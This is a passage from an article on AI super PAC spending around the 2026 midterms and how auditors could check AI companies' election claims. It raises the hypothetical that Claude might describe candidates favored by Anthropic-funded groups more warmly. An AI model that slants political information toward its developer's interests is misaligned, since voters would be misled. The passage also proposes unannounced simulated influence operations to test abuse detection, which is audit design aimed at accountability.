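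Both networks then cut their spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. By 26 October, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million. Any conflict of interest was therefore greatest during the primaries, when Claude users were already asking whom to vote for.

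Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress. Vlasto was working to defeat Bores, and Anthropic had announced its gifts. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that wants candidates with certain views to win also runs a product that describes those candidates to voters.

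No published evidence links Anthropic's spending to Claude's answers, but few people seem to have looked for a link, and existing tests could easily miss one. Public First supports candidates from both parties, so if Claude favored those who want AI regulation, it could still treat Democrats and Republicans equally and score 99% on Anthropic's evenhandedness test.

A better test would use the 68 House and Senate seats where AI super PACs spent money. Researchers could ask Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini the same questions about the candidates, remove the models' names, and have people rate how favorable each answer was. If Claude described Public First's candidates more warmly than the other two did, but showed no such difference in races without AI money, that would be evidence of bias. Comparing several models matters because any chatbot can find super PAC ads, and news stories about them, on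 the web.

### What an auditor would need

Anthropic has proposed AI legislation that would require developers to submit their most dangerous models for independent evaluation. An auditor checking Anthropic's election claims would need similar access to its models, as would one checking OpenAI's or Google's.

| Claim | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| How often people discuss elections | The questions used to label conversations, and a sample that people have labeled by hand |
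| Voting answers use official data | Launch dates for each product, and real answers beside the records the model received |
| The banner directs people to reliable sources | Counts of relevant questions, banners shown and clicks |
| Political evenhandedness | The prompts, the grader, and every failed pair, with the side that got the better answer |
| Misuse is rare | Cases by rule broken, language and method of detection, and permission to test the detection system |
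| Political spending doesn't affect answers | Past versions of the system prompt, and any training material about AI policy or candidates |

For voting answers, the auditor should choose the sample, because a company could pick its best week or its best model. About 1,000 answers would be enough for a useful estimate. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The company could remove personal details before sharing the answers, or let the auditor work on the company's computers without copying anything.

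Random sampling is a poor way to find misuse. At the September rate of 0.002%, an auditor who read 10,000 conversations would most likely find no violations. A more efficient test would be to run 100 simulated influence operations from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who investigate abuse. If the staff caught 80, the true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The company would have to agree in advance, since the auditor would be breaking its rules.

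Companies could publish some of this without an auditor. The 24 organizations behind the June letter asked them to report, before and after the election, how many voting questions people asked and what action the companies took on violations. Anthropic's October and December posts partly cover the voting questions, but they give percentages of conversations instead of counts.

The auditor would also need the right to publish an unfavorable result. Anthropic may have been right to withhold one set of results from the Oxford researchers who used its tool, but an auditor should be able to report that a company withheld something and why. Timing also matters, because if an auditor had found in September that Claude was giving Arizona voters the old signature deadline, Anthropic could have corrected the error before anyone missed the real deadline.
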